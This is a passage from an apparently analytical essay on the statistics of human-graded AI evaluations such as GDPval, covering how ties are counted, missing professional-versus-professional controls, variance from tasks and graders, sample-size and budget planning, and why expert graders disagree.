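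Some evaluations leave out ties. In *GAMEGO* (2026), which tests AI systems that build video games, six reviewers played pairs of games and could choose either game or a tie. The published preference score is wins divided by wins plus losses. GPT-5.2 Thinking would score 63.1% by that method (own calculation). Leaving out ties keeps parity at 50%, but it exaggerates small leads. A model with 15% wins, 5% losses and 80% ties would score 75%, even though graders could seldom tell its work from its opponent's. *GAMEGO*'s tables also give the wins, ties and losses, so readers can see when a score exaggerates a lead.

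Full credit for ties can still be right for some questions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, using GDPval-style tasks. It assigns the task's full dollar value to a deliverable that wins or ties, and nothing to one that loses. If a client would pay the same for either of two equally good reports, a tie is worth as much as a win. *Joules-to-GDP* calls the rule conservative about partial credit, which is true of losses, since a usable but slightly weaker report earns nothing, but the rule gives ties the most credit possible.

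How ties are counted can also change which of two models is ahead. Suppose one model has 45% wins, 5% ties and 50% losses, and another has 40% wins, 25% ties and 35% losses. The first is ahead by five points if only wins count, but the second is ahead by 15 points if ties count as successes. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) had law students and graduate researchers judge how realistic AI-generated judicial questions were, and calculated scores with and without partial credit for ties. But the differences were small and didn't significantly change the order of the models.

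That study also recorded a tie whenever its annotators preferred opposite sides. With half credit for ties, this doesn't change the win rate, because one vote for each side already averages to one half. With full credit, a model that two graders judged at parity with 71% agreement would score 64.5% rather than 50%, because the 29% of comparisons they disagreed on would all count as successes (own calculation).

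A score can also shift when individual graders are unsure. Wrong choices pull it towards 50%, but calling a tie instead of guessing raises a wins-or-ties score. Graders with less time or knowledge might call more ties, which would make the model appear to have improved. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is therefore better than any single way of combining them.

### The missing comparison between two professionals

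All of these calculations assume that an equally good professional would score 50%. A study could measure that score more directly by having a second professional do the same tasks and asking the same graders to compare that work with the original human deliverables. GDPval has only one human deliverable per task, so its data can't provide this control, and its 50% line represents parity with that one deliverable.

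If the second professional won 50% of comparisons, the usual interpretation would be sound. But the original professionals had an advantage because they wrote the tasks, so the second professional might win only 40%. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, would then have done better against the original deliverables than another experienced professional did, yet still be reported as below parity (own example). The control would also measure how often graders call a tie between two human deliverables and how often they agree about them, which would show how much of the disagreement is related to AI.

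Such a control would be expensive but not out of proportion to the rest of GDPval. At the average times Patwardhan and colleagues report, a second set of deliverables for the 220 public tasks would take about 1,500 hours, and three verdicts on each would take up to another 1,200. At the paper's average costs per task and review, the total would be about $136,000 (own calculation), though Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their wage figures probably understate what such experienced people cost. Even a random quarter of the tasks would give a rough idea of whether 50% is the right threshold.

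Published examples of this control for win rates on professional work are hard to find. The closest ones come from marking and peer review, and they suggest that the control can change the interpretation considerably.

*Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) tested an AI system for marking students' answers. The system's marks differed from the official human marks by 1.8 points on average. When other people re-marked the same answers, their marks differed from the official ones by 2.9 points, so by this measure the AI system was closer to the official marker than a second human was. The size of its lead depended on which humans took part. Without the most extreme re-markers, the averages were 1.5 points for the AI system and 1.9 for people, so the gap shrank by about 60% (own calculation).

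For peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares three AI reviewers with two human baselines, the top-rated and the lowest-rated human reviewer, and compares the two humans with each other. The AI reviewers' points were rated more significant than those of either human. On correctness, the gap between human and AI was smaller against the lowest-rated human and was not statistically significant for any of the three AI reviewers. If the study had used only one human reviewer per paper, readers would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of human. But the study measured ratings rather than win rates, so it doesn't show what score a second professional would get in a comparison like GDPval's.

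Resnick and colleagues make the control part of their method. They score human raters against other human raters by the same rule as the classifier, then find how many people's combined judgement is needed to match the classifier's score. They call this number the classifier's rater equivalence. For example, if a comment-moderation program agrees with human raters 80% of the time and one human moderator agrees with the others only 75% of the time, the program is already better by that measure than the person it would assist. A company that looked only at the 80% might decide it was too low (own example, with their 80% figure).

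A model that beats the original deliverables more often than a second professional does could still lose to that professional in a direct comparison, because the model might be strong on the tasks where the original work was weak. An evaluator with both human deliverables could also have graders compare the model's work with the second professional's.

### Do rankings survive the noise?

A defender of win rates can reply that most readers want to know which model is better and whether models are improving, and that grading errors affect those conclusions less. If graders err equally often for every model, their mistakes shrink the gaps between models' win rates but don't change the order. At 71% agreement, a true gap of 10 points appears as about 6.5.

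By this argument, GDPval's large gaps are convincing evidence of progress. With half credit for ties, OpenAI's figures rise from 37% for GPT-5 to 60% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If graders had a constant error rate of 17.6%, the true rise would be larger, from about 30% to 66% (own calculation). Errors of this kind also can't turn a true deficit into a lead, so they give no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the original deliverables more often than it lost to them.

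The reply fails when graders' mistakes favour one model over another. In a hypothetical example, one model's work is better than the professional's in 55% of comparisons, and graders err 17.6% of the time in both directions, so it scores about 53%. A second model's work is better in only 50%, but its errors are harder to spot. Graders wrongly prefer it in 24% of the comparisons where its work is worse and wrongly reject it in only 9% of those where its work is better, so it scores higher than the first model, at 57.5%. Claude's strength in formatting and GPT-5's in following instructions make such a difference plausible, since graders notice a clean layout immediately but may have to check the files to find a missed instruction.

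Small leads are especially easy to overturn. On the GDPval-AA leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons (own calculation), so a slight preference for one model's style could reverse that order.

Combining verdicts can reverse a ranking too. Suppose 90% of professionals prefer model A's work on 40% of tasks, and 45% prefer it on the rest, while 55% prefer model B's work on every task. Averaging individual verdicts gives A a win rate of 63% and B 55%. Taking the majority verdict of a very large panel would give them 40% and 100% (own example). In a case with a true answer, Resnick and colleagues found that a panel of three ranked two classifiers wrongly while single raters ranked them correctly. This reversal occurred only within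 a very narrow range of accuracy, and the scores were almost equal, so they don't claim that it happens often.

Rankings can go wrong even when graders are fair and each verdict is counted individually, if one model's work is consistently close in quality to the professional's and another's is not. One model might be slightly better than the professional on every task, but by so little that graders prefer its work only 60% of the time. A rival that is far better on 70% of tasks and far worse on 30% would score about 69%, because graders seldom misjudge such large differences. The rival has the higher win rate, but a firm that needed every report to be at least as good as its own staff's would want the first model.

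## How many tasks and graders are needed to average out disagreement?

An evaluator can make a win rate more precise by adding tasks, asking more graders to judge each task or dividing the grading among more people. Each option reduces a different part of the uncertainty and costs a different amount. None of them corrects the bias towards 50% that grading errors cause, so the margins below show only how much the observed win rate might have differed with other tasks and graders.

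### Where the variance comes from

Let *p* be the share of qualified graders who would prefer the model's deliverable on a given task. Some tasks suit the model better than others, so *p* varies across tasks, and its variance is the task variance, *V_t*. If an evaluator picks *n* tasks at random, this sampling adds *V_t*/*n* to the variance of the win rate.

A verdict on a task is 1 for the model or 0 for the professional, so verdicts vary around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*). The grader noise, *V_g*, is the average of this variance over all tasks. With *n* tasks and *k* graders per task, there are *nk* verdicts. If the graders deviate from *p* independently, their noise adds *V_g*/(*nk*) to the variance of the average verdict.

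But the same people usually judge many tasks. A grader with a weakness for tidy formatting shifts all of their verdicts slightly in the same direction. If *R* graders share the work equally and their persistent leanings have variance *V_L*, the group's average leaning has variance *V_L*/*R*. Adding the three terms gives (own derivation)

variance of the win rate = V_t/n + V_g/(nk) + V_L/R

The last term doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Five graders who happen to favour models will favour them as much over 10,000 tasks as over 100, and only recruiting more graders makes this kind of chance bias less likely.

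### A worked example

GDPval's published agreement rate lets us estimate the first two terms for a model with a 50% win rate, if we ignore ties. Two graders disagree when one prefers the model and the other prefers the professional, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a grader prefers the model on that task. Grader noise is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 0.29/2 = 0.145 at 71% agreement. The total variance of a single verdict at a 50% win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.105 for variation between tasks.

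The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For now, the calculation leaves out persistent leanings (own calculation).

| Tasks | Graders per task | Verdicts | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | ±6.6 |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | ±5.2 |
| 220 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±4.3 |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | ±3.8 |
| 1,320 | 1 | 1,320 | ±2.7 |

One verdict on each of 660 tasks gives a narrower margin of error than three verdicts on each of 220 tasks, although both require 660 verdicts. The margin is also narrower than it would be with an unlimited number of graders on the 220 tasks, because more verdicts on those tasks don't show how the model would have done on others.

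Task variance matters only if the claim extends beyond the tasks in the test. An evaluator who wants to know only how the profession would judge the model's work on these 220 tasks can drop the first term, and the margin with three graders falls to ±2.9 points. But few people are interested only in these tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, treats an evaluation as an experiment and its score as a noisy estimate of a quantity in a wider population. Anyone who reads a GDPval score as a statement about professional work is treating it as an estimate of this kind.

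### Repeated verdicts on the same task

GDPval has nine verdicts on a model for each task, three for each of the model's three attempts. All nine depend on whether the task suited the model, so the ±2.2-point margin of error calculated by treating all 1,980 verdicts as independent is too narrow.

The correct margin depends on how much the model's attempts at one task vary in quality. GDPval's agreement rate comes from graders who judged the same attempt, so the 0.105 includes differences between attempts as well as between tasks. The margin would be ±4.6 points if a model's attempts at a task were always equally good, and ±3.0 points if they varied as much as attempts at different tasks (own calculation).

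In GDPval's original headline result, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Opus 4.1's in 52.4% of comparisons. If there were few ties, the model was about 2.4 points below parity on these tasks with these graders, which is within either margin. It might well have been level or slightly ahead on another 220 tasks of the same kind.

Clustered standard errors deal with repeated verdicts. The evaluator first averages all the verdicts on task *i* into one task score, *x_i*, and then measures how much these scores vary around their mean, *x̄*:

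standard error = √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin. The calculation needs no separate estimates of task variance and grader noise, since both affect the task scores. According to *evalci*, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) worked out clustered standard errors and power calculations for AI evaluations, and clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. With nine verdicts per task, the ratio can't exceed three, and for GDPval it would be between about 1.4 and 2.1 (own calculation).

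If GDPval's team had collected one verdict on one attempt at each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set, it would have had a margin of ±2.7 points with a third fewer verdicts than it collected. That margin assumes the non-public tasks vary as much as the public ones. But with only one verdict per attempt, the team could not have measured agreement between graders.

### When the same few people grade everything

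A 71% agreement rate can't show how much of the disagreement comes from persistent leanings, because graders can disagree either when they lean in opposite directions or when they are erratic. Suppose graders' personal win rates for the same model have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of these leanings is then 0.0025, less than 2% of the 0.145. The table shows how the margin changes with three graders per task (own calculation).

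| Tasks | No leaning | Leaning, 5 graders in all | Leaning, 50 graders in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | ±5.2 | ±6.8 | ±5.3 |
| 660 | ±3.0 | ±5.3 | ±3.3 |
| 2,200 | ±1.6 | ±4.7 | ±2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.4 | ±1.4 |

With five graders, increasing the number of tasks from 220 to 2,200 narrows the margin of error by only about two points. Clustering standard errors by task doesn't reveal this, because they keep shrinking as tasks are added. At 2,200 tasks, the evaluator would report a margin of about ±1.6 points when the real margin was ±4.7.

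An uneven workload makes this worse. If *s* is each grader's share of the verdicts, the leaning term becomes *V_L* multiplied by the sum of the *s*² values. When one person gives half the verdicts and ten others split the rest equally, this term is as large as it would be with 3.6 equally busy graders (own calculation). This can easily happen when an evaluation lets graders take as many tasks as they want.

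GDPval covers many occupations, and each needs its own graders, so individual graders' leanings probably mostly average out in the overall score. If each of the 44 occupations had five graders, with a standard deviation of 10 points between graders (own example), their leanings would add an uncertainty of ±1.3 points to the overall win rate and ±8.8 points to the win rate for a single occupation.

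### Small differences and small groups

A margin describes a result after the fact. To plan an evaluation, one needs to know how many tasks it takes to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a win rate from parity when the true difference is *d*, at the usual 5% significance level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_t + V_g/k) / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection (the power). Telling 55% from 50% takes about 784 tasks with one grader each or 481 with three. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 tasks with one grader each or 3,000 with three (own calculation, without leanings).

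If graders' leanings vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a panel of fewer than eight graders can't distinguish 55% from 50% with 80% power, no matter how many tasks it judges (own calculation).

Breaking the results down by occupation causes a similar problem. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so with three graders per task, the margin for one occupation is about ±34 points. An observed win rate of 50% would be compatible with anything from 16% to 84%. Counting all nine verdicts per task narrows the margin to between ±20 and ±31 points, depending again on how much the attempts differ. Patwardhan and colleagues chart win rates by occupation, and readers could easily mistake the chart for a guide to which jobs a model does best. Their results by sector are more reliable, but with about 24 tasks per sector, the margin is still around ±16 points with one attempt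 and three graders per task (own calculation).

For groups this small, the ±34 is only a rough guide. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and five results are too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question test of tool use.

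The usual formula for the margin of error clearly fails when a model wins every time. If it wins all five tasks in an occupation, with one verdict on each, the formula estimates the variance as zero and gives a win rate of 100% ± 0. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval from 48% to 100%, so five wins out of five wouldn't establish that the model was above parity (own calculation).

### Dividing a budget between tasks and graders

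More tasks are better than more graders if both cost the same, but a new task can be far more expensive than another verdict on an old one. Suppose that creating a task costs *C_t* and one grading costs *C_g*. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*C_t* + *kC_g*) tasks with *k* graders each. Putting this number of tasks into the first two terms of the variance formula gives

(V_t + V_g/k)(C_t + kC_g) / B

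As *k* rises, the first bracket shrinks and the second grows. The product is smallest when

k = √( (C_t/C_g) × (V_g/V_t) )

so more graders per task are worthwhile if tasks are expensive or graders are noisy. By Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates, a professional's work on a task costs $361 on average and one grading $86. With the variances above, the best *k* is √(4.2 × 1.38), or about 2.4.

That result applies to an evaluation of one model. GDPval used the same tasks and human deliverables for seven models, so each model's share of the task cost was about $52, which lowers the best *k* to 0.9. The table shows the cost of distinguishing 55% from 50% with 80% power (own calculation, rounded to the nearest $1,000).

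| Graders per task | Tasks needed | Cost for one model | Cost for seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | $350,000 | $755,000 |
| 2 | 557 | $297,000 | $872,000 |
| 3 | 481 | $298,000 | $1,042,000 |
| 4 | 443 | $312,000 | $1,227,000 |

For one model, two graders cost almost exactly the same as three, so an evaluator might as well choose three and get a better estimate of agreement. For seven models, using three graders instead of one adds nearly $290,000 to the cost.

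The $361 leaves out the cost of checking tasks, and each GDPval task went through five human reviews on average. If each review cost as much as a grading, the best *k* would rise to about 3.6 for one model and 1.3 for seven (own calculation). The $86 may also be too high for an evaluation of several models, because it reflects the time graders took on first seeing a task, and they presumably work faster once they know the files.

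### The dispute over items and ratings

Researchers disagree about whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) firmly favored more items. They studied professional translators who marked the errors in machine translations by type and severity. Software turned the marks into scores. Three translators rated every system's version of 181 documents, for 15 systems translating from English to German and 13 from English to Chinese.

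The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and compared the studies in pairs. A pair passed only if the second study ranked two systems in the same order as the first every time the first had found a significant difference between them. Studies with one rating on each of *n* documents passed consistently more often than studies with two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents.

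Riley and colleagues warn that the answer could differ elsewhere, depending on whether graders or documents are the larger source of noise. For a plain average, however, the variance formula implies that a single rating per item is best no matter how noisy the graders are, provided new items cost nothing to create. Spreading a fixed number of ratings over more items lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The relative size of the two terms determines only how much the evaluator gains by doing this.

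Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for some scores. They asked how much data it takes to show that one model predicts human ratings better than another. No public dataset had enough ratings per item, so they fitted a simulation to existing datasets, including one of about 107,000 social-media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another whose answers followed a distorted version of it. With the total number of ratings fixed, the better model was easier to identify when there were fewer items with more ratings each, in some cases as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference.

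This result was for the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answer and the average human rating. The researchers also tried "Wins", the share of items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other. For that score, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. Homan and colleagues explain that a small change in the human average often doesn't change which model wins an item, so extra ratings add little.

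The absolute error behaves differently because noise in the human average doesn't cancel out. Suppose people's toxicity ratings for each comment are normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one model always answers 2.0 and another 2.3 (own example). Measured against a single person's rating, the models have average errors of about 0.80 and 0.83, so the better model has almost no advantage. Measured against the average of 100 people, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.30. Collecting one rating on each of many comments would estimate the 0.03 gap more precisely, but it would never recover the 0.22 gap.

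GDPval's win rate is a third kind of score, despite the similar name. It averages the graders' verdicts directly and doesn't measure how close a model comes to a human average. If one grader happens to favor the model on one task and another happens to favor the professional on the next, the two can cancel out, as the variance formula assumes. The argument for 100 ratings per item therefore doesn't apply to GDPval's overall score. It would apply if the evaluator wanted to know what share of the profession prefers the model's work on each task.

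The two groups also differ in what they hold fixed. Riley and colleagues drew new documents for each simulated study when they compared single with double ratings, so their comparison penalized methods that used few documents. Their raters were trained professionals, whereas earlier research they cite needed at least 15 ratings per item from untrained online workers to match the true scores well.

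### Following the same graders from item to item

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The same four researchers returned to the question in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), which tracks individual raters.

They used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. An evaluator draws tasks at random from the existing set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the win rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The interval accounts only for the sources of variation that the evaluator resamples.

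| What the evaluator redraws | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts within each task | Grader noise |
| Tasks, each with all its verdicts | Task variance and grader noise |
| Tasks and graders, separately | Task variance, grader noise and persistent leanings |

Patwardhan and colleagues used the first method to calculate the intervals around their agreement rates. Those intervals show how the rates might change with different grades on the same work, and would probably be wider if they also accounted for different tasks. The third method, sometimes called the pigeonhole bootstrap, keeps only verdicts where a chosen grader judged a chosen task, so it works best when every grader has judged every task.

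Pandita and colleagues had one dataset in which the same 123 people had all rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They compared two simulated models using 5,000 ratings and the majority label for each conversation. When they redrew raters separately for each conversation, the *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019. When they kept the same raters across conversations, it rose to 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

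The results changed more for the toxicity data, where people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers accounted for the batches by redrawing each one whole, together with its raters, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 for several scores, including majority-label accuracy and Wins. For others, including the mean absolute error, it doubled to 1,000.

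In the study, whether it was better to collect more items or more ratings per item depended on the data. For accuracy, one rating per comment was best in the toxicity data, while 40 per conversation were best in the safety data. The wins metric, which had done best with more items in the earlier simulation, did best in the safety data with 100 ratings per conversation, the most tested. The size of the rater pool may explain part of the difference between the datasets. When the researchers cut the safety data to five raters, the results resembled those for toxicity, where each comment had only five ratings to redraw from.

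Pandita and colleagues also summarise *Forest vs Tree*, a 2025 paper by the same group that used five datasets with categories instead of scores. It again found that more ratings per item were better than more items. By their account, a budget of up to 1,000 ratings can be enough to capture the full range of human responses if each item gets more than ten. That is encouraging for a researcher who wants to map disagreement about offensive comments. It is less relevant to GDPval, where a professional takes about seven hours to create an item, because all of these budgets count only ratings and leave out the work of creating items.

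### Comparing models on the same tasks

An evaluator can save considerable work when comparing two models by giving both the same tasks and graders. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose two models each score near 50% on 220 tasks, with three graders per task. The margin of error for the difference between their scores would be ±7.3 points on separate sets of tasks, but ±5.9 on the same tasks if the models' task-level results had a correlation of 0.5 (own example, assuming independent grader noise).

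Riley and colleagues found that having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking for English to German, compared with assigning translations freely. With this arrangement, a strict translator marks all the systems down together, and a translator with firm views on legal vocabulary applies them to every system's version of a contract.

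They also recommend giving graders equal workloads, though their evidence is mixed. Balanced studies were more stable for German, but for Chinese the most unequal workloads did best. The Chinese translators agreed more about the overall ranking of systems and less about individual documents. One translator who graded most of the documents could therefore reach a similar ranking to any other, while results were noisier when several translators each graded a few documents.

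Finally, they recommend, though only weakly, adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This helps with rankings because it stops harsh raters from dominating. It would be a mistake for a claim of parity, because the win rate measures graders' average preference for the model over the professional, and giving every grader the same average would remove that information. Using the same graders for both models doesn't solve this problem either, because a general leaning towards AI work largely cancels when comparing two models but remains in full when comparing either model with a person.

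### Checking whether one grader drives the result

The simplest test for persistent leanings among graders is to calculate each grader's result separately, then recalculate the overall result leaving out one grader at a time. Suppose five graders with equal workloads give a model a 52% win rate. If one of them preferred the model 70% of the time, the other four averaged 47.5%, so the model's apparent lead depends on that one grader.

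In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), Li, Mo and colleagues planned both checks before their evaluation. Their system and 17 practising audiologists held typed consultations with the same simulated patients, in 58 Chinese and English cases. Four audiologists scored the transcripts, two to each consultation, without knowing whether it came from a person or the AI. Some of the four had also supplied consultations, which was not ideal, but the team made sure that nobody scored their own.

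On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.30 and the humans 2.96, a gap of 1.35 points after rounding. Agreement was only moderate, with an ICC of 0.57 for one grader and 0.73 for the average of two. But the graders disagreed a lot only about how much better the AI was, and hardly at all about whether it was better. All four scored the AI higher, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points, and the overall gap stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 when any one grader was left out. In the 115 instances where the same grader scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107.

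The checks gave less support to a second finding, that the AI's lead seemed almost twice as large in Chinese (1.75 points) as in English (0.91). The grader who gave the AI its largest lead had scored only Chinese consultations. Without that grader, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, halving the difference between the languages. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this grader was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. Giving each grader a similar mix of Chinese and English cases would have helped separate these explanations, though not every grader could have judged both languages.

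Four graders are also too few to say much about audiologists in general. The published *p*-value for the main result is about 10⁻²⁰, but it accounts only for chance variation in the cases, not in the choice of graders. If audiologists were equally likely to favour either side, all four would favour the AI one time in 16. If the four graders' individual gaps are treated as a random sample, the margin around the main result widens from about ±0.2 points to at least ±1.1 (own calculation). This overstates the effect of the graders' leanings because they judged different cases.

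Leaving out graders one at a time can't reveal a bias that they all share. All four graders used the rubric that Li and colleagues had used to develop the system, and some of the system's rules match specific rubric items. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. Several members of the team also work for Orka Labs, a company involved in the study. The result is good evidence that the AI scored higher on this rubric, but weaker evidence that it gave better consultations.

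### Planning an evaluation

An evaluator can put these calculations together before recruiting anyone:

1. Decide on the claim and the smallest difference that matters. A claim about each occupation needs enough tasks in every occupation. To detect a five-point lead in all 44 of GDPval's, with three graders per task, would take about 21,000 tasks (own calculation).
2. Run a pilot with at least two graders per task. Half the disagreement rate estimates the grader noise, and subtracting it from the total variance of the verdicts gives the task variance. A small pilot measures leanings poorly. Someone who judges 40 deliverables from a model at parity will have a personal win rate that varies by about 8 points through chance alone, so it is safer to assume some leaning than to conclude that there is none.
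3. Use the costs to choose the number of graders per task, counting task reviews and dividing the cost of each task by the number of models that will share it. Even if the answer is one, a second grader on a random sample of tasks will show how much the graders disagree.
4. Calculate the number of tasks and the total number of graders together, because leanings use up part of the permitted error.
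5. Assign tasks to graders at random within their field, with equal workloads, and have the same grader judge every model on a task.
6. Fix the method of analysis in advance, cluster by task and check the results grader by grader. Publishing each verdict with an anonymous code for its grader lets others repeat the analysis.

For example, suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50% for a single model, with GDPval's variances and costs. With two graders per task, the evaluator would need 557 tasks if no grader had a persistent leaning. If leanings have a standard deviation of 5 points and the evaluator recruits 40 graders, the evaluation would need about 690 tasks. Each grader would judge about 34 deliverables, or more than 60 hours of work at GDPval's pace, and the evaluation would cost roughly $370,000 (own calculation).

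## Can graders be brought to agree without changing what is measured?

Adding tasks and graders averages out disagreement but doesn't remove its causes. An evaluator can also try to reduce disagreement directly, by training the graders, giving them a rubric or asking someone to settle their disputes. Whether this improves the measurement depends on why the graders disagreed.

### Three reasons for disagreement

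A grader may be inconsistent and give the same report a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday. Graders may also differ in severity, so that one marks everything lower than another. Or they may disagree about what good work is. One lawyer might value a cautious memo that covers every risk, and another a decisive one that tells the client what to do.

In the table, four graders score the same four reports out of ten and score them again a month later (own example).

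| Grader | First scores | Second scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 |
| Severe | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 |
| Different standards | 8, 7, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 5, 6 | 6.5 |
| Inconsistent | 6, 5, 9, 6 | 4, 8, 6, 8 | 6.5 |

The evaluator can identify the severe grader from the averages, provided that everyone judges the same reports or receives them at random. The last two graders have the same average as the first, and the evaluator can't tell which of them is inconsistent from one round of scores, only by having them grade the same reports again. To establish that a grader has different standards, the evaluator also needs a pattern across tasks, such as the grader scoring every cautious memo higher than colleagues do and every decisive one lower.

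Pairwise comparisons remove most differences in severity, because a harsh grader marks down both deliverables. GDPval's disagreement must therefore come mainly from inconsistency and different standards, including any persistent preference for one side.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why graders disagree about AI safety in mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

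Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scoring scales and practising on other examples. They then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written each answer.

The overall ICC was 0.269 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.293), so only about 27% of the variance in scores came from real differences between the answers. For individual factors, the ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer conveys the AI's limits. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC to 0.525.

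Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of scores from their mean. It was 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256 points, so it may be quite small. Some of the gap could also arise if nearly all the ADHD answers were good, leaving less room for disagreement.

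The psychiatrists differed in severity too. Expert A's scores averaged 4.19, Expert B's 3.76 and Expert C's 3.64. The largest gap was on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C, who gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, averaged 2.13.

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes, and the three described different priorities. Expert A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and scored it fairly generously if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and never seek help. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI model has no access to, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

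Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks rather than measurement error. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where one grader was consistent, giving 92% of answers the same low score, and explained the reason for it in an interview.

The conclusion is less secure for the other factors. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't measure how inconsistent each psychiatrist was, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews came after the scoring, and people can produce a coherent explanation for scores they gave for other reasons. Each framework had only one representative, so it is unknown whether another psychiatrist who put safety first would have scored like Expert A. The team deliberately chose experts with different specialties and orientations, who may disagree more than three psychiatrists picked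 at random.

Krippendorff's alpha can be negative just because some graders are more severe than others. If one grader gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has ranked any answer above another (own calculation). The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that some experts scored low when others scored high. The positive ICC suggests that, if anything, the psychiatrists ranked the answers slightly similarly.

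Expert C also gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, averaging 4.73 and 4.78, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw more danger in the answers. But elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If that description is right, C saw the least danger, and the claim that C was strict throughout is wrong.

Agreement between psychiatrists can also be low outside AI evaluation. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which clinicians could see the patient, yet their agreement on diagnoses, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition.

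### Why the average may be nobody's view

When Expert A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries, Expert C nearly always gave it a 2, because they disagreed about whether an AI model has to identify itself. The average score of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, although one expert considered it good and the other considered it inadequate.

Averaging can also pick an answer that neither expert would have chosen. Suppose Expert A scores three answers 5, 1 and 3, and Expert C scores them 1, 5 and 4. The averages are 3, 3 and 3.5, so the third answer comes first (own example). That answer may be a sensible compromise, but nobody decided that users needed one, so Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice.

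The average score can be read as an estimate of the score a randomly chosen expert would give, but only if the panel represents the profession. If a panel has one psychiatrist for each of three outlooks, each outlook gets a third of the weight, even if nine in ten psychiatrists share the same one.

Correcting for severity wouldn't solve the problem. An evaluator could add 1.7 points to each of Expert C's boundary scores so that their average matched Expert A's, but that would turn C's opinion that almost every answer was inadequate into an opinion that almost every answer was fairly good.

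### Calibration and missing context

In a calibration session, graders score the same examples and discuss where their scores differ. This helps when someone has misread the instructions or uses the scale unusually, and it takes little time compared with the grading itself. If GDPval had five graders in each of its 44 occupations, a 90-minute session for all of them would take 330 hours, about a sixth of the time needed to grade one model (own calculation, using the earlier estimate of 2,000 hours).

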